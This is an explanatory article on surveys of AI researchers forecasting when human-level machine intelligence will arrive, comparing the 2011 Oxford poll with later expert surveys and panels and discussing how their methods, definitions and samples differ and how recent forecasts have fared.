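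Open source development correlated with extremely good outcomes (0.64), and "other" developers correlated with neutral outcomes (0.66). Respondents generally thought both kinds of developer were unlikely to be first, so a few people who gave those developers high probabilities may account for the correlations.

### Whether anyone can forecast this

Even a representative poll would be of little use if nobody knew how to forecast human-level machine intelligence. Another commenter on *Sandberg, A. and Bostrom, N. (2011): Machine Intelligence Survey* compared the poll to asking the Montgolfier brothers, the pioneers of hot-air ballooning, when someone would land on the Moon. They were experts on what people had already done, but not on what a Moon landing would require. The commenter added that AI had no trend like Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, that forecasters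 could use to work out a date.

Grace and colleagues accept much of this criticism of their own, far larger survey. They note that their respondents were experts in AI rather than forecasting, and that their answers varied too widely to all be close to the truth. They add that the average of many inaccurate guesses can still be fairly accurate. But this depends on errors cancelling out, and people who attend the same conference may well make the same mistakes.

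More recent forecasts of AI have tended to be too cautious. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 people, some experts in subjects such as AI and others "superforecasters" with strong records of prediction. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well overall on 38 questions with answers known by mid-2025. However, its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants, especially the superforecasters, underestimated AI progress.

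These forecasts covered the next few years, so they are only weak evidence about dates such as 2050. But they show that an optimistic group isn't necessarily less accurate. Self-selection makes the 2011 poll a poor measure of what AI researchers in general believed, though it may have brought the median closer to the truth.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025, Katja Grace, who has led the later surveys, replied to the objection about expertise. Grace argues that policy decisions depend on guesses about the future anyway. A government choosing between rushing a technology and regulating it has to guess how large the benefits and harms will be. Where no trustworthy model exists, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. Grace still regards the forecasts as rough estimates and recommends more careful analysis rather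 than acting on the exact numbers.

This defence is weaker for the 2011 poll, which had only 35 respondents, most from outside AI. Grace also argues that surveys can disprove the claim that nobody working in AI worries about an existential catastrophe. That doesn't require a representative sample, since one worried researcher is a counterexample.

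## How the result compares with earlier and later surveys

Polls on human-level machines began long before the 2011 survey. Müller and Bostrom describe one, reported by the AI researcher Donald Michie in 1973, in which 67 British and American computer scientists estimated how many years it would take to build computers with adult human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom list the results as 0% for five years, 1% for ten, 17% for 20, 19% for 50 and 25% for more than 50. These figures add up to only 62, so they are probably numbers of people rather than percentages. The median answer was 50 years, a period that ended in about 2022.

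In 2006, the organisers of AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College, asked their audience for the earliest date at which machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and another 50 chose "never". In the Oxford survey, only two of the 35 respondents thought human-level machine intelligence impossible. Expert opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in five years, so most of the gap probably comes from differences in the audiences and the questions.

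Two smaller polls are closer in time and subject. In August 2007, Bruce Klein, who worked at the AI company Novamente and the Singularity Institute, informally asked people when AI might exceed the human level. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel then polled attendees of AGI-09, a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, and got 21 replies.

The longest series since then is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace has led four times. The latest round took place in December 2024, and its results seem to have come out in September 2026. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) cites that round's forecast for mathematics but not its date for high-level machine intelligence, so the table stops at the 2023 round. The most recent dates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group that answers new questions every month.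 The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the panel's round of 20 April to 11 May 2026.

| Survey | People asked | Replies | Response rate | What the machine must do | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klein, 2007 | – | – | – | Exceed the human level | – | – | – |
| AGI-09, 2009 | Conference participants | 21 | Unknown | Nobel-level research | – | 2045 | – |
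| Oxford poll, 2011 | Conference participants | 35 | 41% | Substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Four groups | 170 of 549 | 31% | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Expert Survey, 2016 | Authors at two AI conferences | 259 to this question | – | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2025 | 2061 | – |
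| Expert Survey, 2022 | Half the authors at the same two | 738 | 17% | As in 2016 | 2029 | 2060 | – |
| Expert Survey, 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 2,778 | 15% | As in 2016 | 2027 | 2047 | – |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Standing panel | At least 264, including superforecasters | – | Beat a top-10% professional at 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost | – | 2050, conditional | – |

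Some of these dates depend on how the analysts processed the answers. Grace and colleagues give 2061 as the 2016 survey's 50% date, while Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives 2058. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts have to make judgement calls both when they fit a curve to each person's answers and when they combine the curves.

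Müller and Bostrom left "never" answers out of their medians. Seven people chose "never" for the 50% date and 28 chose it for the 90% date. If everyone answered the question, the 90% median of 2075 is the middle of the other 142 answers. Counting the 28 as the latest answers would move the median from about the 71st answer to about the 85th, so their 90% date is probably too early.

### What later surveys kept

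Müller and Bostrom tried to word their questions so that the answers could be compared with earlier polls. They asked for dates for the same three probabilities as in 2011, and Sandberg helped them write the questionnaire. They replaced the condition about global catastrophe with a broader one, that science continues without major disruption. The Expert Surveys use the same three probabilities and Müller and Bostrom's condition, so the 2011 format probably reached them through Müller and Bostrom. The format wasn't entirely new in 2011, since the AGI-09 poll had also produced dates for a 50% probability.

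Later surveys reused the five outcome labels with small changes. Müller and Bostrom put "existential catastrophe" in brackets after "extremely bad", where the 2011 form had a slash. Grace and colleagues changed the words in brackets to "e.g. human extinction", which makes extinction one example of an extremely bad outcome.

On average, Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 24% probability to an extremely good outcome, 28% to "on balance good", 17% to neutral, 13% to "on balance bad" and 18% to extremely bad. Unlike the 2011 respondents, they did not favour the two extremes over everything in between. Respondents from two AGI conferences came closest to the 2011 pattern, with 28% for extremely good and 24% for extremely bad. The 100 most cited authors in AI gave only 8% to extremely bad outcomes. In the 2023 Expert Survey, the average for extremely bad outcomes was 9% and the median was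 5%.

### What they changed

Müller and Bostrom dropped the phrase "human-level" because they thought it elusive and likely to put people off, which is why later surveys ask about "high-level machine intelligence". The 2011 survey had asked about dates before promising research approaches. Müller and Bostrom reversed the order, hoping that respondents would first think about what such a machine requires.

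Recruitment changed more. Müller and Bostrom emailed four groups, and response rates ranged from 10% in the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence to 65% among people who had attended AGI conferences that the pollsters organised or hosted. The AGI group so supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and had the earliest median 50% date, 2040. The median for the 100 most cited authors was 2050, the same as in the Oxford poll. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* instead gives 2040 for the most cited authors, a figure apparently copied from the combined results.

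Grace and colleagues took names from publication lists, so a researcher could get an invitation without having shown any interest in the future of AI. For the 2016 and 2022 surveys, they wrote to researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In 2023 they added four more venues and found email addresses for 20,066 of about 21,800 authors.

Grace and colleagues deliberately kept their 2023 invitations vague, giving the topic as "the future of AI progress" and not mentioning risk. This made it harder for people to accept or decline because of their opinions. The researchers also offered $50 to one pilot group and nothing to another. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so they offered everyone the money.

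Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. On average, the Oxford respondents rated such issues as close to a minor research focus. The 2023 survey had a response rate of 15%, compared with 41% for the Oxford poll, but its results are more informative about the field because it drew on a list of AI researchers rather than the people at one conference. Grace and colleagues could also look up non-respondents. They found that authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average author, but that citation counts had no significant effect on the dates people gave.

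### Definitions

The AGI-09 respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would pass a third-grade school exam by 2030, pass the Turing test by 2040 and do Nobel-level research by 2045. These 21 people could thus appear to expect human-level AI in 2030 or 2045, depending on which ability a reader treats as the human level.

The 2023 Expert Survey has a much larger gap. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined 50% date was 2047. Others estimated the same for every occupation, and their combined 50% date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues do not know why they are 69 years apart. Part of the reason may be that the second group first had to consider particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, and was not told to assume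 that science continues undisrupted.

The ten years between the Oxford poll's 2050 and Müller and Bostrom's 2040 may not reflect a change in opinion, since two nearly equivalent descriptions can produce a gap of 69 years. Müller and Bostrom's machine only has to match a typical human in most professions. The 2023 definition by tasks is stricter than the 2011 one because it includes physical work and requires the machine to be cheaper. A consistent forecaster would therefore give it a later date, but the 2023 median is three years earlier than the 2011 median.

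### Question form

The 2023 figure of 2047 combines answers to fixed-probability questions and fixed-year questions, which produce later dates. The Oxford poll used only fixed probabilities, so it is fairer to compare it with the 875 people who got that form in 2023. Their 50% date was 2040, which widens the gap between the two surveys from three years to ten. The 837 people who got fixed years gave 2057, which would suggest that expected dates had moved later since 2011. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate.

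### Overlapping samples

Müller and Bostrom mention a "significant overlap" between the people at AGI-09 and those polled in Oxford. They do not give a number, but at most 21 people can have answered both polls, so the two together include between 35 and 56 people. Their similar dates, 2045 and 2050, therefore support each other less strongly than dates from two separate samples would.

Müller and Bostrom's total of 170 replies has a similar problem. They surveyed four groups and counted each person's reply once for every group that person belonged to. Some people belonged to more than one group, so fewer than 170 people replied.

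Overlap between the respondents to two surveys is useful when researchers can match each person's old and new answers. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues resurveyed people from the 2016 Expert Survey and found that their combined 50% date had moved from 2062 to 2076. The Oxford respondents were anonymous, so researchers cannot match their answers to later ones.

### The same median in 2026

The expert panel's median in spring 2026 was 2050, the same as in Oxford 15 years earlier. The panel answered a different question, so the matching medians don't show that expert opinion has stayed the same.

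Panellists first gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The median answer was 80%. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, if it happened at all. The median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

Combining the two answers gives a later date. Someone who held all the median views would put the overall chance at 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75). If the chance rose evenly between those years, it would reach 50% in about 2057 or 2058. It could not reach 90% before 2100, because the total for the century is only 80%. The Oxford question excluded only a global catastrophe, so respondents who thought the technology might never work had to allow for that in their dates or write "never".

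The panel's definition is also stricter in several ways. The system has to be commercially available, which rules out a model that a company keeps to itself. It has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile and cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. The Oxford definition had no such limits, so a machine could satisfy it years before the panel agreed that artificial general intelligence existed. However, the panel's machine has to outperform the professional on only 90% of the tasks in each occupation, which may be easier than "virtually all".

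Asking what a panel will agree on adds another complication, because respondents have to predict other people's judgement as well as the technology. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanked the institute for correcting an error in how it had presented an earlier question of this kind.

### Years ahead

The median date was 2050 in the 2011 survey, 39 years away, and 2047 in the 2023 survey, 24 years away. Twelve years of that 15-year drop are the time that passed between the surveys, and only the other three reflect an earlier forecast. The surveys also differed in definition, question form and sample, which could easily hide a bigger change or create a false one.

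The Expert Surveys are better evidence because they repeated nearly the same questions. Their 50% date was 45 years away in 2016 and 38 years away in 2022, so the date hardly moved. It then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The four venues added in 2023 do not explain the change, since authors from the old and new venues gave 50% dates within about three months of each other. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* also found that all five groups of experts it reviewed had shortened their estimates in recent years.

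Müller and Bostrom cite an old observation that forecasts of AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when people are asked. The 24 years in 2023 fit that pattern, as do the panel's 24 years in 2026 if one ignores the condition, but the 39, 45 and 38 years in the earlier surveys do not. A shorter distance means that people expect the machine sooner, but it is not evidence that they are right.

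### How recent forecasts have fared

None of the 50% dates in the table has arrived, so only forecasts about smaller, nearer steps can be checked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines the predictions of 421 people, most of whom heard about the exercise on X or through a newsletter. Their median forecast was that the best AI would solve 40% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. They overestimated the score on a set of software problems (forecast 88%, result 80.9%) and underestimated it on a set of cybersecurity tasks (forecast 62%, result 82%). Their largest error was on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they forecast at $16 billion and which reached $30.4 billion.

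Half of these forecasters expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that their success with benchmarks would "naively" suggest that AI is on track for that date, but those who expected it later predicted the benchmarks about equally well. A year of benchmark scores therefore gives little reason to prefer either group's long-range dates.

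The expert panel underestimated how fast AI would progress. Todd, a panel member, predicted in 2025 that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most panellists expected. AI had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a human 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. On 8 May, before the round had closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos.

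Forecasts about mathematics were the furthest off. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing problem by 2050, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which carry a $1 million prize each. In the December 2024 round, the median forecast was about 2054, according to Todd. Members of the expert panel disagreed widely in 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%. AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, according to Todd. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Williams reported in November, settled another.

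One early success doesn't refute a 50% date of 2050, since anyone who gives that date also allows some chance of an earlier one. It is stronger evidence that so many forecasts missed in the same direction. Todd finds that AI experts generally expected progress to be too slow, superforecasters expected it to be even slower, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP or employment. The Oxford definition is about what a machine can do, so errors about abilities matter more for judging the 2050 median than forecasts of economic effects do. Those errors suggest that the median may be too late, though proving theorems and writing software are only part of "virtually all cognitive tasks".

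The spring 2026 panel finished before the autumn's mathematical results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the panel's next round, which was about risks. Panellists change their minds as AI advances. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the share of experts who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century" by 2040, comparable to electricity, rose from 38% to 53%. Panellists may well give an earlier date than 2050 when they are next asked.
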